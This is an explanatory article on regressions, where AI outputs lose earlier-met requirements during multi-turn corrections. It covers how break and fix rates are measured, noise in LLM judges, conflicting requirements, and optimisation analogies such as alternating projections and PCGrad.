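# Regressions when users correct AI outputs over several turns

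## What a regression is when a user corrects an AI's output

People often refine a text, program or image made by an AI system over several rounds, asking for changes to each new version. A regression happens when a new version gets something wrong that the previous version had right. Users can easily miss the error because the new version often includes the change they asked for. The term comes from software engineering, and researchers now apply it to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents.

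Edit requests are common enough to study from chat logs. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) collected 12,298 of them, one per user, from WildChat, a large set of real conversations with ChatGPT models. Users most often wanted changes to code, followed by documents.

### A poster in four versions

Suppose a librarian asks an assistant for a summer concert poster with four requirements: the date 12 June, white lettering on dark green, the programme in a single column, and plain wording with no exclamation marks. The first version has a cello drawn at the foot of the page, which the librarian didn't ask for but likes. It also has the wrong date, 12 July.

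The librarian points out that the date is wrong. Version 2 has the right date, but the programme now runs in two columns. The librarian asks for one column again. Version 3 has one column, but it also has a new line reading "Don't miss it!" and no longer mentions the cello. The librarian asks for plain wording. Version 4 has plain wording, but the date is now 12 July.

| Requirement | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
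|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date is 12 June | not met | met | met | **not met** |
| White on dark green | met | met | met | met |
| Programme in one column | met | **not met** | met | met |
| Plain wording | met | met | **not met** | met |
| Cello drawing (never mentioned) | met | met | **not met** | not met |

A check of only the latest request each time would score the assistant three out of three. But the librarian's final poster has the same wrong date as the first one and no longer includes the cello. The bold entries mark the four regressions.

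The poster is invented, but Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, recorded a run much like it. They had GPT-5.2 review a podcast package for ethics and content safety under 18 requirements, with up to five attempts and a critique after each failure. The first attempt failed requirements 4, 8, 11 and 16. The second failed 8, 11 and 16, the third 4 and 16, the fourth only 4, and the fifth only 11. GPT-5.2 met requirement 4, to flag damaging generalisations about groups, on the second attempt but failed it again on the third. It met requirement 11, to leave seriously unethical content unfixed, on the third and fourth attempts. On the fifth, it met requirement 4 again but failed requirement 11 by proposing rewrites. Failures fell from four to one, but no attempt met all 18 requirements. They chose the run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens, and DeepSeek V4 Pro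 passed the same task on its first attempt.

### The terms

A requirement, which many papers call a "constraint" or "criterion", is a property the output must have, such as a date, a word limit or the behaviour of a function. A correction turn is one round in which the user asks for a change and the system returns a new version, so the poster went through three correction turns. A regression is a requirement that the previous version met and the new version does not. Because the comparison is only with the previous version, the wrong date in version 4 is a regression even though version 1 had the same mistake. The missing cello doesn't count again in version 4 because it was already missing from version 3. The fix rate is the share of requested changes that the new version makes, and the break rate is the share of requirements met by the previous version that the new one no longer meets.

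A requirement can regress only while it is active, meaning that the user has neither withdrawn nor replaced it. If the librarian had asked for navy instead of green, the missing green would not be a regression. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a study of coding agents that work from clients' requirements, uses the client's final confirmed version of any requirement that changed. Yen and colleagues call a criterion broken only if it passed before, it fails now, and no request in the feedback refers to it. Vague requests make it harder to tell whether a requirement is still active. If the librarian asks for something "more festive", two careful graders could disagree about whether that withdraws the ban on exclamation marks, and they would then report different numbers of regressions for the same poster.

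The risk of a regression also depends on how the system makes the change. Full regeneration means producing the entire output again to change part of it, so each time the librarian corrects a date, the assistant has to redraw the cello and might leave it out. A local edit changes only a marked part and copies the rest unaltered, so the cello stays when the assistant edits the date line. But a local edit doesn't suit every request. Halving the length of an essay or changing its tone affects nearly every sentence.

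### Requirements the user never stated

The cello is the awkward case in the table because no message in the conversation mentions it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, study requirements that users expect but never state. For example, a user who asks an AI to delete old documents to free up space expects it to keep active projects and files with no backup. They tested 16 models on 205 such scenarios, and the best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of them. That figure understates how well the models of early 2026 would do in ordinary use, because the study kept only scenarios that at least one frontier model had failed.

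Their hidden requirements exist before the work starts, and a thoughtful assistant could infer them from the situation. But the librarian had no wish for a cello until one appeared, and then was satisfied and said nothing. The only evidence for the requirement is that version 1 contained the cello and the next message complained about something else. This evidence is weak because the librarian might just as easily have missed the cello or not cared about it.

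Users rarely specify in an edit request what should stay the same. Kikuta used an LLM to split every request into atomic requirements, each pairing a target with a change, such as the date line and its new content. This format was designed to describe what people ask for, and it does that well enough, but it has no place for what should stay as it was. A system that treats such a list as the whole job therefore has no record of what to preserve.

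Graders face the same difficulty when they decide which unstated requirements it is fair to enforce. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter had two independent experts review each scenario, partly to confirm that the expectation was not just its author's own. No such panel would have listed the cello in advance. Evaluations that grade against a list written beforehand will therefore miss this sort of regression, and their counts are probably too low for work such as posters, where much of what the user likes was never in the brief.

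### Where the word comes from

"Regression" here is the programming term, not the statistical method. According to Pezzè and Young's textbook chapter *Regression Testing* (2007), a new version of a program regresses when it stops correctly doing something that it should have kept doing. In their example, a programmer adds a guard to an array to stop an overflow, and the guard causes a failure where other code uses the same array. The glossary of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board, ISTQB (2018), defines a regression more broadly as any degradation in quality that comes from a change. The broader definition suits images, since a poster's green may get a little muddier with each version even while people would still call it green.

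The usual defence is the regression test, a check that programmers rerun after every change to see that earlier behaviour still holds. NASA's *SWE-191*, a rule for its software projects, requires project managers to plan and carry out such testing to show that no defects have entered software that had already passed its tests. The simplest policy is to rerun every test, which can take hours or days for a large product. Pezzè and Young note that some old tests become obsolete because they check features that the new version has deliberately changed or removed. They advise deleting these tests, which raise false alarms if they stay in the suite. When a user corrects an AI's output, the counterpart of an obsolete test is a requirement the user has withdrawn.

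Coding benchmarks turned this practice into a way of grading AI systems. The best known, SWE-bench, tests whether a model can fix issues that were already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each problem comes with two sets of tests that the model doesn't see. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and should still pass after the fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* calls these regression tests. A fix counts only if both sets pass. For the librarian's first correction, the date would be the only fail-to-pass test. The colours, columns, wording and cello would all be pass-to-pass tests, and version 2 would fail the one for columns.

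Pass-to-pass tests catch real regressions. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) reports on seven models tested on 300 tasks in five programming languages. Some failures might have suggested that the tests were too narrow, but they were often valid regressions that the pass-to-pass tests caught.

A failed test is not always the model's fault, though. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor that also requires new tests to pass without breaking existing functionality. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use it. Some tasks had hidden tests for requirements that were missing from the prompt and could not reasonably be inferred from it. Others had tests that covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes passed. Unfair tests inflate the number of regressions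 counted, while tests with poor coverage miss real ones.

### Three settings that studies often mix

SWE-bench grades a single change. Research on longer exchanges uses at least three set-ups, and a result from one may not apply to the others.

In one kind of case, the target is fixed from the start and the user steers toward it, as with the librarian's poster and the runs that Yen and colleagues recorded. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks with fully definite targets. One of its test sets, ZebraLogic, consists of grid puzzles with exactly one solution, and a solver program tells the model which cells are wrong and what belongs there. A correct cell that turns wrong after such feedback is clearly a regression. The paper lists this corruption of correct content as one of the recurring ways in which feedback fails, alongside models that ignore the feedback and models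 that accept it but make new errors further on. However, the solver is an unusually well-informed user. It checks every cell each time, whereas a librarian who is annoyed about two columns may not reread the date.

In other conversations the requirements grow. A new request may contain facts that the system could not have known, as when one user in Kikuta's data asked for an e-mail to mention that the team's regular Monday meeting could host a training session. Judging from the reported scores, about a quarter of the test requests brought in new information like this. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied growing requirements under controlled conditions, taking 542 small Python tasks through the same eight turns. The model wrote a function, added checks on its inputs, made it accept numbers written as text, and then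 added caching (storing results for reuse). Later turns included restructuring the code and, finally, making it faster. After every turn, the researchers reran the tests that came with the original task. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks ended with a lower pass rate than they started with.

New requirements can clash with old ones here, unlike in a puzzle with one solution. For example, an input check that is slightly too strict will reject something the function used to accept. The study's tests cover only the behaviour that the first turn asked for. If the caching added at turn four disappeared at turn six, no test would detect it, so the real losses may be larger. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, were also old by the end of 2026.

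The remaining set-up involves no corrections. A user hands over a chain of edits and, for lack of time or expertise, doesn't review the results. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) simulated this across 52 professional domains. It paired each editing task with its inverse, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by category and then merging them back into one. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original ledger, so any difference is damage. After 20 edits, the three strongest models tested, all from early 2026, had lost an average of 25% of the document content. Each edit ran in a fresh session, so a long chat history didn't cause the damage. Because nobody stepped in, each edit started from a document that already contained the errors of the one before.

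The 25% from Laban and colleagues is the share of a document's content that was lost, while the 40 to 73% from Ma and colleagues is the share of tasks that lost anything at all, even a single test. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that delegation is safer.

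## How regressions are counted, and why small break rates stall progress

To count regressions, researchers check one list of requirements against two successive versions of an output. Each requirement has one of four outcomes:

| | New version meets it | New version fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version met it | kept | broken |
| Previous version failed it | fixed | still failing |

Broken requirements are the regressions, so the break rate is:

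break rate = broken / (kept + broken)

The fix rate is:

fix rate = requested corrections that the new version makes / requested corrections

If the new version also repairs something the user never mentioned, that gain enters neither rate.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) sorted outcomes the same way when studying the replacement of an old prediction model by a newer one. It called a right answer that turns wrong a "negative flip", but its negative flip rate divides the number of these flips by all samples, including those the old model got wrong. If a version meets 8 of 12 requirements and the next one breaks 2 of those 8, the break rate is 25% but the negative flip rate is 17%.

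Partial credit complicates the definitions. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that research a question on the web and then revise their report over several turns. A grading model scores each requirement 0, 0.5 or 1. Any drop in a requirement's score counts as a regression, but a requested fix succeeds only if the score reaches 1, so an improvement from 0 to 0.5 is still a failed fix.

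### A rising score can hide regressions

Suppose a brochure has 12 requirements and the user asks for three corrections each turn, all of which the system makes.

| | Met before | Kept | Broken | Fixed | Still failing | Met after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 50% → 67% |
| Turn 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 67% → 75% |

The score rises on both turns, even as the break rate rises from 17% to 25%. An average shows only the difference between fixes and breaks. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, the agent DR Tulu gained 0.6 points of average coverage after a correction but broke 25.6% of the requirements it had previously covered.

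The librarian's poster is a starker case. Each of its four versions met exactly three of the four stated requirements, so the average stayed at 75% even though every correction broke something.

### What the common measures miss

The poster's four stated requirements can also show how the main measures differ.

| Measure | Result for the poster | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Break rate | 1 in 3 at every turn | Old losses that nobody has repaired |
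| Share of original tests still passing | 3 of 4 in every version | Requirements added later, and breaks that a fix offsets |
| Share of past corrections still in force | 2 of 3 at the end | Anything the user never had to correct |
| Round-trip reconstruction | Not applicable | Which step did the damage |
| Strict score | Fail | How much broke, and whether it was repaired |

Ma and colleagues measured regressions by the share of original tests that still passed. When a later turn moved the function into a class, they changed how the tests called the code but not what the tests checked, so the versions stayed comparable. They also reported a "survival rate" for tasks that passed every test at the start. This measure is lenient because a task survives as long as half its tests still pass.

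An agent can make nine out of ten corrections every turn and still undo many of the earlier ones. The ordinary fix rate doesn't include these losses, but they lower the share of past corrections still in force, which Chen and colleagues call the "all-history incorporation rate". One agent's rate fell from 90% to 66% in two further turns.

Laban and colleagues' round-trip reconstruction method needs no list of requirements because it pairs each edit with its inverse. A program written for the document's type extracts the content before and after the two edits and scores how well the versions match. For a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while writing 0.2 kg or reordering the ingredients doesn't affect it. The method works only for edits that can be undone, and it gives a score only after every second edit. A model that barely attempts the first edit also has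 little to undo and could score well, so Laban and colleagues had to check separately that models weren't doing this.

Strict scores allow no break at any step. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave coding agents chains of 20 requests and ran hidden tests after each one. On the ordinary score, which requires only that the final code pass every test, agents succeeded on 51% of chains. On the strict score, which also requires every request to pass at its own step and no passing test ever to break, they succeeded on 39%. Strict scores fall as conversations get longer, even if the system gets no worse. With a 5% chance of a break per turn, only 36% of 20-turn conversations would be free of breaks.

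### Why progress stalls

Suppose the current version meets k requirements and the user asks for one correction per turn. The system makes the correction with probability p, and it breaks each of the k requirements with probability b. On average, k(1 − b) requirements survive and p are added, so the expected number after the turn is:

k(1 − b) + p

Progress stops when this equals k. At that point the expected losses, kb, match the expected gain, p, which gives:

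k = p/b

For a 12-item brief with p = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the plateau is 9, because a version that meets 9 requirements gains and loses an average of 0.9 requirements per turn. Each turn closes only a fraction b of the remaining gap on average, so a draft that starts at 5 averages about 7.6 after ten corrections. A draft that starts at 11 drifts down toward 9 if the corrections continue.

The plateau is an average, and individual runs move above and below it. A version that meets all 12 leaves nothing to fix, which lowers the long-run average slightly, to about 8.6. Under these assumptions, about one turn in 22 produces a complete version.

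Making the requested corrections more reliable helps little. Raising p from 0.9 to 1 moves the plateau only from 9 to 10, while cutting b from 0.1 to 0.08 moves it past 11. Longer briefs need lower break rates, because the plateau reaches the full list only if b is no more than p divided by the number of items. With p at 0.9, that limit is 7.5% for 12 items and 1.8% for 50.

The last correction is hard even when b is low enough. At b = 0.05 the formula gives 18, more than the 12 items available, so the average keeps rising toward 12. But to go from 11 requirements met to all 12, the final fix must succeed, with probability 0.9, and the other 11 requirements must all stay met, with probability 0.95^11, or about 0.57. The chance of both is about 0.51, and at b = 0.1 it is 0.28.

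### How well the assumptions hold

The value p = 0.9 is realistic because the agents that Chen and colleagues tested made about 90% of requested corrections. The other assumptions are rougher.

Tests tend to break together. Ma and colleagues found that most programs that were correct at the first turn kept passing most of their tests. But three open models with 32 billion parameters each ended up failing every test on 10.6% to 29.2% of the tasks they had solved at the first turn. If tests broke independently, so many total failures would almost never occur.

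This clustering doesn't change the plateau, because the expected loss is kb whether requirements break singly or all at once, but it does change the chance of completing the brief. If the 11 requirements always broke together, that chance at b = 0.05 would be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, instead of 0.51. Two systems with the same break rate can therefore differ greatly in how often they deliver a clean turn, so it would help if studies reported both measures.

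**Systems also make unrequested gains.** DR Tulu's small rise in coverage is hard to explain without them. A report that covers half of 18 requirements, a typical number for that study, would lose about two if a quarter of the nine broke. The one requested correction would regain less than one, so the score should fall by about eight points. Partial credit explains some of the gap, but even if each break lost only half a requirement's credit, the score would still fall slightly. Unrequested gains probably account for the rest.

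In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked a model to revise answers without telling it what was wrong. The share of constraints the answers met rose from 84% to 87%.

If each failing requirement that the user didn't mention has a chance g of repair per turn, the plateau in a brief of n items becomes:

k = (p + g(n − 1)) / (b + g)

With g = 0.05, the 12-item brief settles at about 9.7 items met instead of 9. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the case in which every failing item has the same chance f of repair, whether or not the user asked for it. The paper derives that the share of items met then settles at f/(b + f).

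They tested this by asking eight models the same questions again for five rounds. Rates measured in a single round closely predicted later accuracy, which converged to the same level whatever its starting point. The questions were separate, though, so a wrong answer to one couldn't damage another. The experiment supports the arithmetic but doesn't test what happens when requirements share one document.

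**Break rates can change during a conversation.** For three of the five agents that Chen and colleagues tested, the average break rate fell from 33% to 21% over several turns. For five of the six models that Ma and colleagues tested, the largest losses came at turn two or three. Systems may become more careful, or fragile requirements may simply break first, leaving sturdier ones. Ma and colleagues put every task through the same eight turns, so their data can't separate the effect of the turn number from that of the request. Cuadron and Gupta, by contrast, found that the failure rate per request didn't fall over the chain of requests.

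Fix and break rates also depend on the feedback. When Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers using feedback from a judge that couldn't see the constraints, the share that passed fell from 84% to 70%, and it fell further with more rounds. A user who misremembers the brief could do similar damage. Asking for several corrections at once seems to help. Chen and colleagues found that it kept the fix rate high and lowered the break rate, so each turn made more net progress.

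### Telling regressions from judging errors

A program can check a date or run a test and get the same result every time, but for a requirement such as plain wording, researchers usually use an LLM as a judge. If the judge passes an item in one version and fails it in the next, even though the item hasn't changed, the count includes a regression that never happened.

How often a grader changes its verdict when it grades the same item again varies widely. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 510 checklist items five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. The wording of the checklist also matters. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 graded items five times, and its verdicts varied on 2% of the items written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but on 9% of those written by the smaller Qwen3-32B. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*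 (2026), one judge gave consistent verdicts on only 71 of 82 items.

The usual precaution is to set the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reran four judges ten times at this setting as they compared pairs of answers. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the models being compared. Extra reasoning may not help either. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had a judge grade 400 unchanged code patches five times, and its grades varied less with reasoning turned off than at a medium setting.

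Even a small rate of grading errors can obscure a low break rate. Suppose a judge gets each verdict wrong 5% of the time, independently, and grades the same output twice against 12 items, of which the output meets 9. Each item has a 4.75% chance (0.95 × 0.05) of passing and then failing. The judge passes 72.5% of items the first time, on average, so the apparent break rate is 4.75/72.5, or 6.6%, although the output has not changed. If a new version really breaks 5% of the items the old one met, the measured rate is about 11%.

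False fixes are as common as false breaks in this example, so they cancel out in an average score. That fits *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), where regrading a set of medical answers on another day changed individual comparisons but not the overall conclusions. But a break rate counts changes in one direction only, so the errors don't cancel. Grading errors can also change pass/fail verdicts on whole outputs, since one changed item may be enough. In *RubricCraft* (2026), 14.5–16.5% of such verdicts changed across three gradings of the same files.

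Repeated judging reduces the noise. If errors are independent and occur 5% of the time, a majority of three verdicts is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But real errors cluster on borderline items. Ayyagari found that a judge that flipped about 5% of its verdicts overall flipped about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. At a 40% error rate, a majority of three is wrong 35% of the time. This may be why *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that majority voting helps consistently but with diminishing returns.

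Keeping the vote counts is better than keeping only the majority result. An item that drops from five passes out of five to none has almost certainly regressed, but one that drops from three to two is probably borderline.

Researchers can measure the remaining noise with a no-change control, in which they submit the same output twice as if it were two versions. Any breaks the judge reports are false. In the 12-item example, the false break rate would be about 6.6%. Subtracting that from the measured 11% leaves 4.4%, close to the true 5%.

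A clean control doesn't prove that the judge is any good. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of identical answers and counted how often they preferred one. A Qwen2.5-32B judge with strict instructions never preferred one in 102 pairs. But when the answers differed, it picked the one labelled better only 58.8% of the time, against 82.4% with neutral instructions. A judge that always answered "tie" would also pass the identical-pairs test. Researchers therefore also need a control in which they remove something on purpose and measure how often the judge detects the break.

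Together, the two controls allow a fuller correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for judged accuracy that also works for breaks:

true break rate = (r + s − 1) / (s + d − 1)

Here r is the measured break rate, s is the share of intact items that the judge marks as intact, and d is the share of real breaks it catches. With r = 0.11, s = 0.934 from the no-change control, and d = 0.95 from the planted breaks, the corrected break rate is about 5%.

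Neither control fully covers rewording, because a real revision often rephrases a sentence it keeps, and the judge may respond differently to the new phrasing. Chen and colleagues checked for this by hand. Two of them reviewed 30 requirements the judge had marked as broken and agreed with at least 95% of its verdicts on both the original and revised reports. The sample contained only breaks the judge had reported, so it provides little evidence about breaks the judge missed.

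## When requirements compete with one another

Some breaks are unavoidable because the new request rules out something the user asked for earlier. The plateau formula treats even these as breaks that a better system could avoid. Treating each requirement as the set of all outputs that meet it helps tell the two kinds of break apart. A 100-word limit, for example, is the set of all texts with at most 100 words. The feasible set is the overlap of these sets, which contains every output that meets all the requirements. If it is empty, every version will fail at least one requirement, however good the system is.

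### A word limit against eight facts

Suppose a museum wants a notice of at most 100 words that covers eight facts, and each fact takes 15 words. Eight facts take 120 words, so no notice meets both requirements, and the feasible set is empty. The museum can have six facts in 90 words, seven in 105 or eight in 120. This is a trade-off, since covering more facts makes the notice longer. All three notices are on the Pareto front, the set of outputs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another.

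If a draft has six facts in 110 words, and an editor could cut 20 words and keep every fact, then losing a fact when the museum asks for a shorter notice is an avoidable regression. But if the draft has eight facts in 120 words and no words to spare, shortening it means dropping at least one fact.

The front also depends on the assumption that each fact takes 15 words. A writer who can state each fact in 12 words will fit all eight into 96, and the conflict disappears. So a trade-off that one system runs into may come from that system's own limits.

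Conflicts become more likely as the number of requirements grows. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) built test prompts from 36 kinds of requirement that a program can check, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a banned letter. Her compatibility checker rejected about 32% of random combinations of four requirements and about 98% of combinations of 12. Ordinary briefs probably contain fewer conflicts, since users rarely ask for some of the things tested, such as sentence lengths that form a palindrome.

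### Repairing one requirement at a time

Suppose the user complains about one broken requirement at a time, and the system fixes each with the smallest possible change. Mathematicians call this procedure alternating projections, where a projection moves a point to the nearest point of a set. *Alternating Projections* (Boyd and Dattorro, 2003) describes it for two sets, starting in one, projecting onto the other, projecting back, and repeating. If the sets overlap, include their own boundaries, and are convex (a straight line between any two points of a set stays inside it), the points get ever closer to one that lies in both sets.

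Ginat (2018), in *The Method of Alternating Projections*, gives an example that anyone can try with a piece of string and two paperclips. The clips divide the string into three sections, and the aim is to make all three equal. Folding the left end over to the right clip, and sliding the left clip into the loop, makes the left and middle sections equal. Doing the same from the right makes the middle and right sections equal. On a 90 cm string the lengths might go like this:

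| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Fold from the left | 37.5 | 37.5 | 15 |
| Fold from the right | 37.5 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| Fold from the left | 31.9 | 31.9 | 26.3 |
| Fold from the right | 31.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 |

Each fold undoes the equality that the previous fold created, so a pass/fail grader would count a regression each time, even though the error halves with every fold. The pass/fail counts would be the same if the error never shrank.

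The error shrinks more slowly when the sets meet at a smaller angle. If two straight lines cross at an angle θ, projecting a point from one line onto the other leaves cos θ of its distance to the crossing. At 60 degrees, the angle in the string example, each step halves the distance, and seven steps bring it below 1% of its starting value. At 10 degrees, each step leaves 98.5% of the distance, and getting below 1% takes 301 steps. *The rate of linear convergence of the Douglas-Rachford algorithm for subspaces* (2013) gives the rate for a full round of two projections as cos² θ, or about 97% at 10 degrees.

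Lines at right angles correspond to requirements that don't interfere, such as a poster's date and its colours, so one repair of each is enough. Lines at a small angle correspond to requirements that can be met together only in a version far from the current one. If the museum's facts can fit into 12 words each, the solution is to rewrite every sentence. A system that only adds a missing fact or trims a few words when asked will approach that solution very slowly.

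Parallel lines never meet, so a point projected from one to the other and back alternates between the same two places forever. Boyd and Dattorro note that the method behaves the same way for convex sets that don't overlap, settling on the closest pair of points, one in each set. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an e-mail request that asks for exactly five sentences and also for at least ten. A user who complained about each requirement in turn would get five sentences, then ten, then five again.

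### Where real outputs depart from the geometry

The method converges because each projection brings the point closer to every point in the overlap. When a system repairs x by moving it to y, the convex set lies entirely on the far side of y. The angle at y between x and any point z in the overlap is therefore at least 90 degrees, and Pythagoras' theorem gives:

(distance from y to z)² ≤ (distance from x to z)² − (distance from x to y)²

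This guarantee doesn't apply to corrections of text, code or images, partly because the sets are rarely convex. For example, a blend of two good posters is usually a bad poster. *Alternating projections with applications to Gerchberg-Saxton error reduction* (2021) notes that the method may fail to converge even if only one set is non-convex.

For example, suppose a booklet's page count must be a multiple of 4 for printing and a multiple of 5 for five equal chapters. A 16-page draft fails the second requirement, and the smallest fix is to cut it to 15 pages. That fails the first requirement, and the smallest fix is to return to 16. If each correction makes only the smallest fix, the draft alternates between 15 and 16 pages forever, although 20 pages would meet both requirements.

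The geometry also assumes that each repair is the smallest possible, but AI systems often change much more than they need to. The librarian's poster, for example, gained a second column when only the date was wrong. The method must also keep returning to every requirement that the current version fails. Boyd and Dattorro allow any order as long as this happens, but a user who has stopped checking the date won't ask for it to be corrected again. Finally, the sets must stay fixed, but users change their minds as they see new versions.

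### The smallest change that breaks nothing

A better aim than repairing one requirement at a time is to look for a single change that satisfies all of them. Let x be the current version, N the set of outputs that carry out the new request, and R₁ to Rₘ the sets for the active requirements that x already meets. If d(x, y) measures how much a new version y differs from x, the problem is:

minimise d(x, y) over all y in N ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₘ

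A solution makes the correction and breaks none of the listed requirements. For the booklet, the solution is to go straight to 20 pages.

The distance d protects details that the list of requirements leaves out. Nobody told the assistant to keep the cello, but removing it would increase d without helping to correct the date. This protection depends on how d measures difference. Counting changed words is suitable for correcting a wrong date, but when a user asks to halve an essay, counting lost facts would be more useful.

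Even when repairing one requirement at a time succeeds, it can change more than necessary. Ginat points out that with general convex sets, the method may not end at the common point nearest to the starting point. Dykstra's algorithm, a variant from the 1980s, does find that point. But both methods rely on exact projections, and there is no known formula for projecting a poster onto the nearest version with plain wording.

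### When no output meets everything

If the feasible set is empty, the system has to give something up or ask the user. There are three standard ways to decide. A weighted sum scores each output and lets gains on one requirement pay for losses on another. Hard constraints reject any output that fails a requirement. A strict priority order satisfies the most important requirement as fully as possible and uses the others only to choose among what remains. For the museum notice, suppose the weighted sum gives one point per fact and subtracts a penalty for each word over 100:

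| Rule | Notice chosen |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, penalty 0.05 per word | 8 facts, 120 words |
| Weighted sum, penalty 0.10 per word | 7 facts, 105 words |
| Weighted sum, penalty 0.25 per word | 6 facts, 90 words |
| Both requirements as hard constraints | None |
| Strict priority, word limit first | 6 facts, 90 words |
| Strict priority, facts first | 8 facts, 120 words |

With the middle penalty, the weighted sum picks a notice that breaks both requirements. That may be a sensible compromise, but the museum might prefer to keep at least one intact. With hard constraints, the system produces no notice, which is useful if it then tells the museum why. A strict order is predictable but can be extreme. If facts come first, the system would accept a notice of any length to include one more fact.

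A priority order also needs a rule for what counts as a conflict. *ConInstruct* revised ambiguous cases, such as "150–200 words" paired with "brief". *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly limits conflicts to instructions that no response could satisfy together, such as "answer in English" and "answer in French". It leaves out constraints too vague to have a clear opposite.

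When He and colleagues took 100 instructions and added requirements that contradicted existing ones, chat models were more likely to follow a conflicting requirement if it came later in the prompt. In a conversation, this would favour the newest correction over an earlier requirement. That is the right choice if the user has changed their mind. But a museum that asks for two missing facts may not have realised that adding them would exceed the word limit, in which case it hasn't withdrawn the limit.

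The models rarely pointed out conflicts. When an instruction contained one or two, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the six models tested, mentioned them in 45% of cases. It detected conflicts well when asked to look for them, scoring 87.3% on a measure that accounts for both missed conflicts and false alarms. When prompted to look for conflicts and ask about them, GPT-4o asked about 96% of conflicting instructions, but also about 40% of instructions with no conflict. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

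Vasileva also gave 15 models 444 prompts whose requirements provably could not all be met, and found a pattern in which ones the models dropped. When a prompt banned a letter but required a word containing it, the models kept the word in 73–100% of cases and obeyed the ban in 0–7%. Across all the impossible prompts, the models obeyed bans on a particular word 93% of the time but met requirements for precise counts about 1–3% of the time. A user who cares most about exact length is therefore unlikely to get it when requirements conflict.

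### Conflicting gradients in training

Researchers who train one model on several tasks face a similar problem. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and each task's gradient gives the adjustment that would improve that task fastest. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, meaning that they point partly in opposite directions.

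Suppose a model has two weights. Task A improves fastest along its gradient, (4, 0), and task B along its gradient, (−1, 1). Adding the two gives a combined step of (3, 1). The effect of a small step on a task is proportional to the dot product of the step and that task's gradient, which for B is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2. The combined step therefore makes B worse, because A's gradient is so much larger.

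Yu and colleagues' remedy, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

new g_A = g_A − (g_A · g_B / ‖g_B‖²) g_B

Here A's direction becomes (2, 2) and B's becomes (0, 1), for a total of (2, 3). The dot products with the original directions are now 8 for A and 1 for B, so both tasks improve. The paper argues that conflict is harmful mainly when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the rate of improvement changes sharply along the step. It proves that, for two tasks under simplifying assumptions, PCGrad reaches either the best combined result or a point where the gradients are exactly opposite. At such a point, as on the Pareto front, no small step can improve both tasks.

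More recent work has found limits to PCGrad. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) studied a model that both interprets and produces images, and found that the gradients for the two tasks were almost at right angles. PCGrad then has almost nothing to remove, and the result is nearly the same as adding the gradients. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which uses PCGrad's projection to train agents that call software tools, notes that the projection doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

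Objectives can also interfere without strong gradient conflict. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) trained small language models to answer maths problems correctly, briefly and clearly, using nine ways of combining the three goals. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method, while brevity and clarity improved. When the same procedure was used with Qwen3-1.7B, most methods improved all three. The goals were evidently compatible, and the losses depended on the model.

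All this applies more to training than to a single edit. A correction in a chat doesn't change the model's weights, so there are no gradients to project when an assistant breaks a column layout while fixing a date. Gradient conflict could matter if developers train a model both to make requested changes and to leave everything else alone.

### The all-at-once test

To find out whether a regression was avoidable, a tester can submit every active requirement, including the new one, as a single request in a new conversation, generate several outputs, and run the same checks on each. If any output meets every requirement, the requirements are compatible, so a conflict between them did not cause the regression.

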